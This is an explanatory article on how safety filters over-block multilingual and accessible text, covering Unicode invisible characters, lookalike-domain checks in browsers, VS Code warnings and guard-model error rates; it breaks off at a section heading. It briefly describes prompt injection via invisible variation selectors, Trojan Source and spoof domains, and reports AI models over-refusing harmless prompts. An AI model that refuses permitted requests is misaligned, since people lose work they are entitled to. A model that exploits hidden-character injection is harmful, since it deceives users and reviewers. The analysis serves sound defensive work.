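# The costs of over-blocking in safety filters for multilingual and accessible text

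## How text filters work and how their errors are counted

Over-blocking is the rejection, alteration or deletion of harmless text for safety or security reasons. Websites, programming tools, social platforms and AI models all filter text because some people write to deceive readers, break programs or get dangerous instructions out of a model. Every such filter makes mistakes, and the mistakes tend to cluster. A rule designed with English in mind usually lets English through but makes mistakes on Persian, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, the scripts of India, minority scripts and emoji, and sometimes on text adapted for screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind users. Judging whether a filter is worth using despite these mistakes takes some knowledge of how computers store text, and a little arithmetic.

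### Code points, scripts and invisible characters

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. The Unicode Standard, which the Unicode Consortium maintains and practically all current software follows, gives each character a number called a code point, written with the prefix U+. The Latin letter a, for example, is U+0061. A character in this sense is an abstract unit of writing, while a glyph is the shape a font displays on the screen. *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, distinguishes the two because they do not match one to one. An Arabic letter has a single code point but up to four shapes, depending on its position in the word, and what a reader sees as one character may be several code points in a row. A filter that processes text one code point at a time can therefore split such a character without its programmer noticing.

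A script is a set of letters used to write one or more languages, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari (the script of Hindi). Unicode gives letters from different scripts different code points even where they look the same. Cyrillic а, for example, is U+0430, but it looks like the Latin letter in most fonts. Version 17.0 of Unicode covered 172 scripts (Unicode Consortium, 2025). Version 18.0 added 13,007 characters in September 2026, for a total of 172,808. The Unicode Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) lists new currency signs for the Maldives, the United Arab Emirates and Oman among the additions. A filter that admits only the characters on a list from 2025 will reject a price with the new Omani sign until someone updates the list.

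Text can contain invisible characters that tell software how to break, join, order or display the text around them. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes what each kind is for.

| Invisible character | Code point | One legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps two letters from joining, as standard Persian spelling requires |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Joins letters in several scripts; also binds several emoji into one |
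| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break in Thai or Khmer, which put no visible spaces between words |
| Direction controls | Twelve characters, among them U+200E and U+200F | Keep an English name in its right place inside an Arabic or Hebrew sentence |
| Variation selectors | Several ranges, among them U+FE00 to U+FE0F | Pick one form of the character before them, such as a variant of a Chinese character |
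| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | Spell out the region inside the flag emoji of Scotland and Wales |

Software that does not support an invisible character should generally show nothing in its place. This was a sensible fallback for old programs, but it means that a person and a machine can read different things in the same line. Attackers exploit this difference, for instance in prompt injection, where they plant text in material an AI model reads so that the model takes it for instructions. The Unicode Consortium's announcement of version 18.0 cites research that used runs of invisible variation selectors to attack AI applications. The simplest defense is to delete every invisible character.

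The standard warns against "blind filtering" of the two joiners, but the warning concerns search and spell-checking rather than security. Software may usually skip joiners when it compares words, except in scripts, most notably the Indic ones, where a joiner can be part of the spelling. Skipping a joiner during a search can cause errors, but deleting it is worse because it also changes the stored text.

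### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filters are character rules, which delete, replace or reject text based on one code point or a few adjacent ones. They usually run in a sanitizer, code that deletes or rewrites parts of a text before a program stores, shows or passes it on. Many sanitizers also apply normalization, which rewrites text so that equivalent characters get the same code points. A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that only resemble each other in use. The Unicode Consortium advises caution with NFKC because merging can erase distinctions that matter, for example in mathematical notation. It says a program can get most of the benefit without harm by normalizing a temporary copy for comparison and keeping the original. In *Unicode Source Code Handling*, Leroy and Davis (2024) similarly ask programming languages not to silently normalize the pieces of text that a program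 contains, and they write that "the solution is not to forbid" direction controls.

A character rule can also depend on context. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that the Consortium define "misplaced" invisible characters, such as a variation selector with no suitable character before it or a tag character outside a valid flag. They proposed that software display these as a missing glyph, the box that appears when a font lacks a shape, so that users can see something is there. Such a rule leaves ordinary Persian and Hindi text unchanged. Version 18.0 adopted at least part of the idea, with recommendations for making irregular variation selectors visible.

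A character rule that was once safe can also start causing errors when Unicode changes. Unicode withdrew support for tag characters in version 5.1, and code that deleted all of them then harmed almost nobody. Versions 8.0 and 9.0 brought the characters back for flag emoji, so the same code now damages flags.

Filters are not the only cause of lost characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden marks in text across 40 language varieties, lists copying and pasting among the routine operations that can drop zero-width characters without any attacker or security rule. Because only some tools drop these characters, the writer of a damaged word often cannot tell which program damaged it.

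Some filters search text for strings that match a list of words or patterns. They are fast, and anyone can read the list to see why a filter flagged something. But they don't take context into account, so they treat a slur in an insult the same as that slur quoted in a complaint about the insult. How many errors this causes depends on the patterns. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of methods for detecting AI agents that go rogue, a pattern-based detector caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. An AI model judging the same material caught 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones.

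Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a score. A guard model is a classifier that labels text going into or out of an AI model as safe or unsafe. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the company Reflection that reads a user's request or an assistant's answer and gives it 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Unlike a list, a classifier can take context into account, but it also learns accidental patterns in its examples. In an early design of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, non-Latin script was enough to raise the score.

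Finally, an AI model may itself refuse a request. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the models also learn to decline harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. No separate component does the blocking, so an operator cannot easily switch it off or adjust it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the language model RWKV-6 refused 32.0% of harmless prompts that sound provocative, while another, Zamba2, refused 3.0%. Adding a safeguard that acts only when a detector fires left both rates unchanged, and the detector never fired on 100 harmless prompts, so all of the over-refusal came from the models themselves.

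These filters differ in what they show the user. Character rules mostly act without notice. A sanitizer returns text that looks complete, and the writer may blame the font, the phone or their own typing. A word list may produce an error message, a row of asterisks, or a post that nobody else can see. With a classifier, the operator decides whether a given score triggers a notice, human review, or an unannounced cut in how many people see the post. *Iris Content Guard* works on logged conversations, so the user sees nothing. A refusal by an AI model is the most visible, since it is the reply, although the stated reason may not be the real one. People complain about blocks they can see, so an operator who counts complaints will undercount silent alteration, possibly by a lot.

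### Error rates and thresholds

Two rates measure a filter's errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, so a filter that catches 95% of attacks has a false negative rate of 5%. Neither rate means much without the other. As *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* notes, a model that refuses every prompt reduces the success rate of attacks to zero.

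The operator of a classifier sets a threshold score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. By default, *Iris Content Guard* flags an item when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5. To compare it with other models, Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold at the lowest point where it flagged no more than 5% of safe items, and counted the harmful requests it caught. Their model caught 78.6%, and the next best caught 66.1%.

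The same test shows how a high F1 score can mislead. F1 is a common measure that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5%, close to the 88.8% of *Iris Content Guard*, but under the 5% limit on false alarms it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. The scores it assigns to requests are mostly close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards real violations along with the false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. They built *Iris Content Guard* for English, and a threshold that meets the 5% limit on English text may not meet it on Urdu.

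Better training does not always ease the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model for prompt injection and disguised attacks, whose developers added training data in six rounds and changed the training objective once. When the model improved at catching disguised harmful requests, it repeatedly blocked more harmless requests in similar disguise, and when it blocked fewer of those, it missed more harmful ones. The final model had a false positive rate of 26.8% and a false negative rate of 15.6% across the test sets. Harmless text in an unusual form seems to be the hard case. This is a problem for multilingual and accessible text, which often has an unusual form compared with a filter's training data.

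A filter's false positive rate also depends on the text it is tested on. Variants of *PGuard* (2026), another guard model, wrongly blocked an average of 6.12% to 15.35% of queries in XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They blocked 3.69% to 5.05% of ordinary harmless text traffic, and at most 0.60% of harmless traffic that mixed text with other media. Each figure applies to certain users, so none is the single true rate.

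For character rules, the average false positive rate can hide a very high error rate in one language. Suppose a service receives 999,000 harmless messages, 10,000 of them in Persian, and a rule mangles 8,000 of the Persian messages and nothing else. The false positive rate is 0.8% overall, which most engineers would call excellent, but 80% for people who write in Persian.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

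Because most messages are harmless, a filter with a low error rate can still stop far more harmless messages than attacks. If 1,000 of a million messages are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks stops 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, a rate close to what *PGuard* showed on ordinary text, it stops 49,950 harmless messages. About one in every 54 messages it stops is an attack.

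In general, if a share p of messages are attacks, the filter catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of its flags that are correct is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

Most flags in this example are wrong mainly because attacks are rare (p is small). If attacks made up a tenth of the million messages, the same filter would stop 95,000 attacks and 45,000 harmless messages, and about two flags in three would be right. Tests often contain a large share of harmful items, so a filter can look far better in testing than in use. In *StepShield*, 91% of the pattern-based detector's alerts were false even though 8.1% of cases were bad, a fairly high base rate. With 1,000 attacks in a million messages, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% just for wrong blocks to equal caught attacks.

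Suppose the filter works worse in another language and wrongly flags 20% of harmless messages there. Out of a million messages in that language, again including 1,000 attacks, it still stops 950 attacks but also blocks 199,800 harmless messages, four times as many as in the first language.

A missed attack may empty a bank account, while a wrong block may take half a minute of someone's time. Counting messages ignores this difference. We can account for it by estimating how many wrong blocks would do as much harm as one missed attack. The net gain from the filter is then 950 times that number, minus the number of wrong blocks.

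| Cost of one missed attack, in wrong blocks | Net gain at 5% wrongly flagged | Net gain at 20% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −49,000 | −198,850 |
| 100 | +45,050 | −104,800 |
| 1,000 | +900,050 | +750,200 |

The filter breaks even when one successful attack does as much harm as about 53 wrong blocks in the better-served language, or about 210 in the other. Between those two figures, the same filter with the same settings helps one group and hurts the other. Well above them, it does more good than harm in both languages, as defenders of strict filters rightly say. If one successful attack can take over a company's systems, preventing it may be worth 50,000 small annoyances.

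There are two reasons to look beyond the total. The first is that operators rarely choose between this filter and no filter. Suppose a stricter threshold raised the catch rate from 95% to 97% and the false positive rate from 5% to 8%. This would stop 20 more attacks and 29,970 more harmless messages, or about 1,500 wrong blocks for each extra attack. If stopping one attack justifies 1,000 wrong blocks, the filter as a whole is well worth having but the stricter threshold is not, and an operator who looks only at the total would miss this.

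The other reason is that missed attacks usually harm the operator, or at least the operator has to answer for them, while wrong blocks harm the writer. An operator who decides alone how many wrong blocks one missed attack is worth will probably set that number high. The 950 is also the less reliable of the two numbers, since an attacker whose message fails can try something else, whereas people who write in Persian will go on writing in Persian.

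### What a wrong block costs the writer

So far, every wrong block has counted equally. In practice, wrong blocks have several kinds of costs, which depend a good deal on the type of filter.

The most obvious form of over-blocking is rejection, as when a form does not accept a name or a model does not answer. The writer at least knows that the text was blocked.

Errors that change a text's meaning are harder to catch. Unicode has a little-used set of invisible marks that separate a note from the words it explains. If a filter deletes only the marks, the note runs into the sentence. According to the Unicode Consortium, the result can be unreadable or have "an opposite meaning". The Consortium advises keeping everything or deleting the marks together with the note between them. Direction controls carry a similar risk because many of them work in pairs. Removing one of a pair can scramble the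 order in which a mixed Arabic and English line appears. If the line is a dosage or an address, this error does far more harm than a half-minute delay, and people may not notice it until later.

A user whose message is wrongly blocked may reword it, switch to English, file an appeal, or type a name without the character needed to spell it correctly. Each step is small, but if each of the 49,950 wrong blocks took two minutes to deal with, the total would be 1,665 hours for every million messages, or 6,660 hours at the 20% false positive rate. Errors also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day through a filter with a 20% false positive rate can expect four wrong blocks daily, and learning to phrase things differently will not help much if the cause is the spelling of the person's language.

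Some people respond to over-blocking by leaving the service, which distorts the measurement of its other harms. Suppose that of 999,000 harmless messages, 900,000 are in a language where the filter wrongly flags 5%, and 99,000 are in one where it wrongly flags 20%. The overall rate is 6.5%. If half of the second group's messages disappear because people have given up, the rate on the operator's dashboard falls to 5.8%, even though the filter has not changed.

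## Lookalike characters in browsers and code editors

Lookalike characters from different scripts, such as Cyrillic а and Latin a, can look the same to a reader, but computers treat them as distinct. Attackers use them to register web addresses that look like a bank's, or to add a variable to a program whose name looks identical to that of an existing one. Browsers and code editors both filter for lookalikes, largely with the same Unicode data, but the filters differ greatly in how much they bother people who write in non-Latin scripts. This depends largely on whether a filter compares whole names or flags single letters.

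### Unicode's lookalike table and script rules

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), the current version of Unicode Technical Standard 39, describes how a program can detect lookalikes. The standard covers identifiers, which are names that must refer to exactly one thing, such as domain names, usernames and variable names in code. It does not cover ordinary text.

The standard includes a table that assigns each character a prototype, which stands for all characters of that shape. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and the prototype of the joined letter œ is o followed by e. The table has about 6,565 characters, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. To compare two names, a program computes a "skeleton" of each one. It splits accented letters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters and replaces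 each remaining character with its prototype. If the skeletons match, the names are lookalikes. For example, "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic. Hadley and Pournader warn against displaying skeletons or using them to normalize text, so the original name should stay as the writer typed it.

The table is deliberately broad. If A resembles B and B resembles C, it treats A and C as lookalikes too, even if nobody would confuse them. Hadley and Pournader accept some odd matches because this rule keeps the comparison simple. A bigger problem arises when a program checks whether a name could have a lookalike in another script. So many Latin and Cyrillic letters match that this test flags many legitimate names in both scripts. The English word "scope" fails because Cyrillic letters can spell something that looks identical. Checking whether a name resembles a specific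 name that people might be looking for is much more useful.

Technical Standard 39 also grades names by how they mix scripts.

| Level | What a name may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation | circle |
| Single script | One script; Japanese, Chinese and Korean each count as one | молоко |
| Highly restrictive | As above, or Latin together with Japanese, Chinese or Korean | ビタミンb6 |
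| Moderately restrictive | As above, or Latin with one other recommended script, except Cyrillic and Greek | HTTPसर्वर |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of allowed characters | Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | Characters outside the allowed set as well | A name in a limited-use script |

The last row matters most for small languages. The allowed set omits obsolete letters and technical symbols, which few people will miss in a domain name. It also omits whole scripts that Unicode classes as "limited use", meaning that people write in them today but in smaller numbers or fewer settings. The standard's procedure first checks for characters outside the allowed set, and a single one makes the name Unrestricted. A name written entirely in a limited-use script therefore gets a worse grade than Toys-Я-Us, which mixes Latin and Cyrillic.

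Hadley and Pournader describe limited-use scripts as common candidates for programs to add back. They also say that examining these scripts for lookalikes has not been a priority, so the table is less useful to a program that adds one.

### How Chrome displays a domain name

The domain name system was built for unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. Names with other characters use an encoded form called punycode, which begins with xn--, so the Austrian railway's name öbb becomes xn--bb-eka. A browser can display either form, and choosing between them is its main defense against lookalike domains.

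*Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, a policy document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, sets out the checks a domain name must pass to appear in its own script. Chrome checks each part of the name between the dots separately. It displays the coded form if the part contains a character that is outside the allowed set of Technical Standard 39 or on Chrome's own list of blocked characters. It does the same if the part combines digits from two number systems or mixes scripts beyond roughly the "highly restrictive" level. Chrome also removes accents, computes the skeleton and compares the result with a list of popular domains, so "googlé" appears in code.

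Chrome used to allow somewhat more mixing of scripts. In the note on the stricter rule, Chromium's developers argued that the major registries, the organizations that run endings such as .com, already refused most mixtures of Latin with other scripts. They reasoned that honest owners would lose practically nothing, while users would gain protection under endings with laxer registries. This argument seems right for domain names but would be a poor one for usernames or program code, where no registry has already imposed the rule.

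The page still loads, but the address bar shows a coded form of the name that the site's own readers cannot recognize. The code may well look more like fraud than the name would have. A business that paid for a name in its own language loses much of the benefit.

### Cyrillic names after 2017

A name written entirely in Cyrillic passes any test for script mixing. In April 2017 the security researcher Xudong Zheng demonstrated this by registering a .com name in Cyrillic letters that looked like "apple". Chrome added a check for such names the same month.

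Chrome currently shows a Cyrillic part of a domain name in Punycode, its encoded form, if every letter looks like a Latin one and the ending is neither in Cyrillic nor host to many Cyrillic domains, as .ru and .ua are. The Russian word молоко (milk) contains л, which resembles no Latin letter, so it appears in Cyrillic under .com. Роса (dew) looks like "poca" because all its letters resemble Latin ones, so it appears in Punycode under .com. Both words appear in Cyrillic under .ru, unless one looks the same as a popular domain.

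The rule is fairly narrow, since most Russian words contain at least one distinctive letter and the owner of роса can register it under .ru. Still, the owner of a short name may lose the use of .com for reasons that have nothing to do with the site, and the list of exempt endings is a matter of judgment. An earlier version of the checker, Chromium (2017), exempted the country endings of Bulgaria, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, as well as .su and the Cyrillic ending рус. It did not exempt .mk or .mn, although Macedonian and Mongolian also use Cyrillic. Speakers of those languages could avoid the problem by using endings written in Cyrillic.

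The same version allowed several characters only under certain domain endings: the Icelandic letters þ and ð under .is, the Azerbaijani ə under .az, and the Catalan raised dot under .cat, and then only between two l's. It also removed U+02BB, a character resembling a quotation mark, from the allowed set. Hawaiian uses that character for a consonant, the ʻokina, but had no domain ending of its own where an exception could apply. For Ethiopic, the script of Amharic, the programmers listed only the most obvious Latin lookalikes, partly to reduce false positives, according to a comment in the code.

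The protection also works in only one direction. Hadley and Pournader suggest that a browser may want to alert users to the Cyrillic lookalike of "circle" under .com, and also to the Latin "circle" under .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russia. Displaying a name's coded form can help only with the first, because a plain Latin name has no separate coded form. Russian readers get less protection from this policy than English readers and face most of its drawbacks.

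Firefox, by contrast, uses Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, which combines a list of trusted registries with a test that all the letters come from one script or an approved combination. In 2020, manishearth pointed out in *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts* that Firefox still displayed an all-Cyrillic "pope" under .com. The policy avoids blocking legitimate Cyrillic names but lets more imitations through. When a user of Mozilla's bug tracker asked why Firefox displayed names with the Turkish dotless ı, the answer was that blocking them would discriminate against valid Turkish words, since "it's the World Wide Web, not the English Web".

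Chrome also shows a full-page warning when a site's skeleton matches that of a top 500 domain or of a site the user has recently visited often. The warning does not appear if the user already visits the suspect site regularly or has clicked past the warning in the same tab. Someone who owns both the accented and unaccented versions of a name can avoid the warning by redirecting one to the other. Password managers help too, because they will not fill in a password on a lookalike domain. The coded form therefore has to stop only the imitations that these other defenses miss. Chromium's policy document gives no estimate of how many imitations they miss, or of how many legitimate names are shown in coded form.

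### Scripts in "purgatory"

In 2020 manishearth, a Mozilla contributor who also worked on Unicode's rules, reported that Firefox displayed Javanese domain names as Punycode, an encoded form that begins with "xn--". Indonesia's registry, PANDI, had begun to sell names in Javanese script under .id. The names did not mix scripts or resemble English brands. Firefox encoded them only because Javanese was classed as a limited-use script, which put its letters outside the allowed set. Chrome treated them the same way.

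Unicode's own experts had already noticed that the classification could be arbitrary. *Proposal to Adjust Identifier Properties* (Freytag, Davis and Suignard, 2019) compared Unicode's list with the characters that ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, had approved for top-level domains. Unicode's recommended scripts did not include Cherokee, Canadian Syllabics, Ol Chiki (used for Santali in India) and some African scripts, although the proposal described the communities using them as "in principle not much different" from communities that write with extra Latin letters. ICANN's research had also found 21 characters in everyday modern use that Unicode still marked as uncommon, technical or obsolete. These included ɛ and ɔ, which are ordinary letters in Akan and Ewe, and the proposal suggested moving all 21 to the recommended group.

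The proposal also gives a reason for caution. Drawing up rules for a script at ICANN takes sustained work by the people who use it, and by 2019 no community using a script outside the recommended list had done that work. An English-speaking browser programmer can't work out alone which letters look alike and which combinations make sense.

Cherokee was the difficult case in the Firefox discussion. Its inventor drew on the shapes of Latin letters, and one participant worried that admitting all limited-use scripts would admit Cherokee without enough testing. But the same participant thought Cherokee was no more problematic than Cyrillic and Greek, which browsers already allowed. Manishearth added that most Cherokee letters resemble Latin capitals, while domain names normally appear in lowercase. Javanese and Balinese seemed less risky still. Some of their letters might be mistaken for each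 other in certain fonts, but a standard Windows font already had a worse problem with Tamil and Malayalam.

Manishearth asked the Unicode Consortium to change the classification. By manishearth's account, the Consortium refused in 2020 because the change would increase the attack surface of every program that follows the default. Its members agreed that it was unfair to leave living scripts in "script purgatory" with no way out, and manishearth and others planned to write clearer criteria. The refusal made sense for a default that thousands of programs copy without much thought. Browser makers have less excuse for following the default, because they can examine one script at a time.

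manishearth then tried to do roughly that. A patch for Firefox would have admitted 929 characters from four scripts: Javanese, Balinese, N'Ko (used for Manding languages in West Africa) and Canadian Syllabics (an official writing system in Nunavut, Canada). Nobody in the discussion objected to admitting these four. Reviewers asked for a page documenting Firefox's rules, an announcement and, at first, a switch to undo the change. The work stopped there, and about three years later someone wrote that the matter seemed to have "fallen through the cracks".

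Version 18.0 of Technical Standard 39 still puts limited-use scripts outside the allowed set, and Chrome's policy is still to display a name as code if it contains any character outside that set. Every name in a limited-use script therefore appears in code, whatever it says, which is a false positive rate of 100%. The number of people affected is probably small, and a PANDI supporter in the Firefox discussion called Javanese domain names "a bit of a novelty". The same person said the failure still mattered because people trying to revive a script need to show newcomers that it works on a screen, and each failure makes that harder. A low count of affected names is weak evidence that the harm is small, because few people will buy a name that browsers don't display in its own script.

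### Email addresses and forms

Technical Standard 39 also has a profile for email addresses. The part before the @ must use allowed characters, stay within a chosen limit on script mixing, and contain no direction controls or other invisible formatting characters. The ban on invisible characters excludes Persian words that need a zero-width non-joiner. The sender's display name has much looser rules and may include emoji.

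Hadley and Pournader suggest several responses to an address that fails. A provider might refuse to register it or offer an appeal. A mail program might not turn it into a clickable link, or might mark it with a wavy underline. They describe the answer to a flagged registration as a "soft no" that the user can appeal with more information. The mail industry's anti-abuse group, M3AAWG, is stricter. Its guide to Unicode abuse lists characters in limited use by "very small communities" as disallowed, alongside phonetic letters and mathematical symbols.

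Many websites reject far more than either document recommends. The Universal Acceptance Steering Group, which works with ICANN's support to make software accept every valid domain name and email address, found in surveys of large websites that only a minority accept an address written wholly in a non-Latin script. Security rules can explain little of this. A Chinese or Hindi address in one recommended script passes the Unicode profile, so a form that rejects it most likely uses an old pattern written only for English addresses. Fixing the pattern would not weaken protection against lookalikes, so this problem is much easier to resolve than that of Cyrillic names under .com.

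### Trojan Source and GitHub's warning

In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed Trojan Source, a group of attacks that exploit differences between what a programmer sees and what a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, reads. Direction controls can display parts of a line in a different order from the one the compiler reads, so harmful code can pass human review. Lookalike letters in function or variable names can also hide harmful code from reviewers.

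GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, responded by adding a banner to affected files. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* explains that hidden direction characters can swap segments of text, and advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows these characters. Anyone who uses them intentionally and correctly can ignore the warning. The banner is mild compared with other cases of over-blocking because it doesn't delete or block anything.

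The banner appears whenever a file contains these characters, regardless of what they do. A direction control is unusual in a project that has never contained Arabic or Hebrew, so the warning deserves attention there. In a project with a folder of Arabic translations, though, the banner may appear on many harmless files, and reviewers will learn to scroll past it even when it marks a real problem.

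The banner can also miss the problem. Leroy and Davis show that ordinary Hebrew letters, without any invisible characters, can make a line of code display in a misleading order. A filter that looks only for hidden characters leaves that line unmarked. The Unicode working group behind their standard also objected to how the flaw had been described. *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2022) lists the group's first goal as getting "more accurate wording" from MITRE, the organization that runs the public catalogue of software flaws.

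### VS Code's boxes around letters

GitHub's notice recommends Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) because the editor highlights direction controls by default. In late 2021 VS Code also began to draw a box around any character that resembled a basic Latin letter or symbol. People who wrote in Persian, Arabic and Korean soon complained. For example, VS Code boxed the Persian letter ه and warned that readers might confuse it with the Latin o.

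Unicode's lookalike table pairs the Persian letter ه with the English o, since both can be a small closed loop. But nobody reading a Persian sentence mistakes one for the other, and ه ends a great many Persian words. If one letter in twenty is ه, about 87% of 40-letter lines will contain at least one and get a warning box. Other Persian letters are affected too, so the share of lines with a box would be even higher.

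VS Code's developers then changed the rule so that the editor ignores a lookalike if its word contains no basic Latin characters and has at least one letter that resembles none of them. The Persian word خانه (house) begins with خ, which resembles no Latin letter, so the editor no longer draws a box around its ه. This narrower rule loses very little protection, because a word with a clearly foreign letter cannot pass for an English one. VS Code also exempts letters that are common in the language of its menus or of the operating system. The exemption covered the languages into which Microsoft had translated VS Code, which did not include Persian or Arabic.

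VS Code still flags some harmless text. It puts boxes on words made up only of lookalikes. In Persian, these include the plural ending ها when the writer puts a space before it, as many people do. In Russian, they include the one-letter words а ("and"), о ("about") and с ("with"), unless the user's system is in Russian. VS Code also flags names that combine languages. In a variable called HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request"), it boxes at least four of the six Cyrillic letters because the name also contains Latin ones. By default, it highlights lookalikes in quoted text, but it highlights them in comments only in folders the user has not marked as trusted, which removes much of the remaining annoyance.

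### What Technical Standard 55 advises

After Trojan Source, the Unicode Consortium published Technical Standard 55 as guidance for makers of programming languages and editors. In it, Leroy and Davis call highlighting single letters that resemble Latin ones "ill-advised". They say the false positive rate is unacceptable when people write in non-Latin scripts, though they give no figure for it. They also argue that users of these scripts would have to turn the warnings off, even though they are the people most likely to run into lookalikes by accident.

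For example, a programmer wants to name something HTTPОтвет ("HTTP response"). After typing HTTP, the programmer forgets to switch keyboards, notices that the letters are coming out in Latin and deletes the ones that look wrong. The Latin O looks right, so it stays. Everywhere else in the program the name has a Cyrillic О, so the compiler reports that the name does not exist. Rereading the code won't reveal the mistake, because the two letters look the same. If the lookalike warnings have already been switched off because of their false positives, the programmer gets no warning about this real error.

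Leroy and Davis recommend that a tool warn when two different names in the same program have the same skeleton, and leave a name alone if it resembles no other name. A variable named with the Cyrillic letter с causes no warning until somebody adds one named with the Latin c. Simple editors can compare names within one file, and better ones across a project. A compiler knows where each name is usable, so it can ignore pairs that are never usable at the same point. This method avoids the false positives that the simpler ones produce, but it is the hardest to build. The Rust compiler already compares all names within a package.

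Comparing names works only when both are available, so the standard also checks for mixed scripts. Checking whole names would reject HTTPЗапрос, so Leroy and Davis split names at capital letters and underscores. This gives HTTP and Запрос, each in a single script. A piece that mixes scripts gets a warning only if it could be mistaken for one that doesn't. Строкa, with a Latin a at the end, gets a warning because it looks like an ordinary Russian word. Δt, a symbol used in physics, doesn't get one because neither letter has a lookalike in the other's script.

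For invisible characters, the standard also considers context. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, and without it the letters spell the man's name Behrooz. A tool should accept the character there and warn where it changes nothing, such as between two Latin letters. In their 2022 proposal, Leroy and Davis noted that Rust and Python refused both joiners in names, although some languages need them, while accepting 256 variation selectors that hardly anybody needs. Most of those selectors have no visible effect in almost any context. Leroy and Davis argued that a tool that already warned about variation selectors could admit the joiners at no extra risk.

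Direction controls should stay legal too. Most of the danger disappears if the editor displays each name, comment and quoted string as a separate unit, so that Hebrew inside a comment cannot rearrange the code beside it. VS Code has done this since version 1.66, apart from a detail in how it treats comments. Code is also displayed as plain text, as in emailed patches. For these cases, Leroy and Davis describe a tool that removes unnecessary direction marks, inserts the right ones and reports an error when it cannot make a line display correctly. A project that required this step could warn only about lines that remain misleading, instead of about every direction control.

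Other recommendations deal with over-blocking that has little to do with attacks. Many projects check that names in code follow a style, such as lowercase words joined by underscores. A check that accepts only lowercase letters rejects every name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, because those scripts have no lowercase. A check that forbids capitals has the same effect on English and accepts names in the other scripts. Leroy and Davis also advise against warning about lookalikes of quotation marks inside quoted text, since curly quotation marks are normal there. They advise against relying on color alone to show where a comment ends, since some programmers cannot see the difference.

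Neither Technical Standard 55 nor Technical Standard 39 reports error rates for its methods on real code or real domain names. The case for comparing names rests on reasoning and worked examples. It is persuasive for ordinary programs but weaker for a site like GitHub, where a reviewer may see only the changed lines and the matching name may be in a file that is not shown. Leroy and Davis want the check to run in the writer's editor, or at the latest during compilation, because by the time of review the programmer has already spent time on a confusing error message.

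## The Persian non-joiner in domain names and WordPress addresses

The zero-width non-joiner causes trouble in web addresses because it is invisible but changes the shape of the letters around it. The rules for domain names originally required deleting it and later allowed it in certain positions. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, used to keep the character in page addresses but began deleting it in 2021.

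### One Persian word with and without it

In Persian, which uses the Arabic script, the word نامه (nāme) means a letter that someone sends. "A letter" is نامه‌ای, with the ending ای added. Standard spelling puts a non-joiner between ه and ا, which keeps them from connecting without adding a space, so ه has the closed shape it takes at the end of a word. Without the non-joiner, the two connect and the word becomes نامهای, which means "names". The Unicode Consortium's *Allowing Joiner Characters in Identifiers* (2007) used this pair to show that the non-joiner can change a word's meaning.

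Modern spelling usually writes "names of" with a non-joiner too, but places it one letter earlier, as in نام‌های. A filter that deletes the character therefore turns "a letter" and "names of" into the same six letters, and nothing in the word shows which one the writer meant.

Persian writers use the non-joiner constantly, for example before the plural ending ها and after the verb prefix می. On a Persian keyboard in Linux, they can type it by pressing Shift and the space bar together, according to an issue page kept by the developers of LibreOffice, a free office suite.

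### Sinhala and other scripts

Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, needs the non-joiner's counterpart, the joiner (U+200D). The "Sri" in the country's name is ශ්‍රී, which has five code points: a consonant, a virama (a sign that removes the vowel a consonant otherwise carries), a joiner, a second consonant and a vowel sign. The joiner makes the font fuse the two consonants. Without it, they stand side by side with the virama showing: ශ්රී. A reader can probably still work out the misspelled name.

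In 2007 the Unicode Consortium's *Allowing Special Characters in Identifiers* listed Arabic, Persian, Sinhala, Khmer and Malayalam as languages where the treatment of joiners in names might matter, and proposed similar exceptions for Mongolian's own invisible characters. In their study of hidden marks in text, Nemecek and colleagues inserted joiners into English but not into Arabic-script languages or many Indic ones, where the joiners would have visibly changed the words.

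### From deletion to a rule about context

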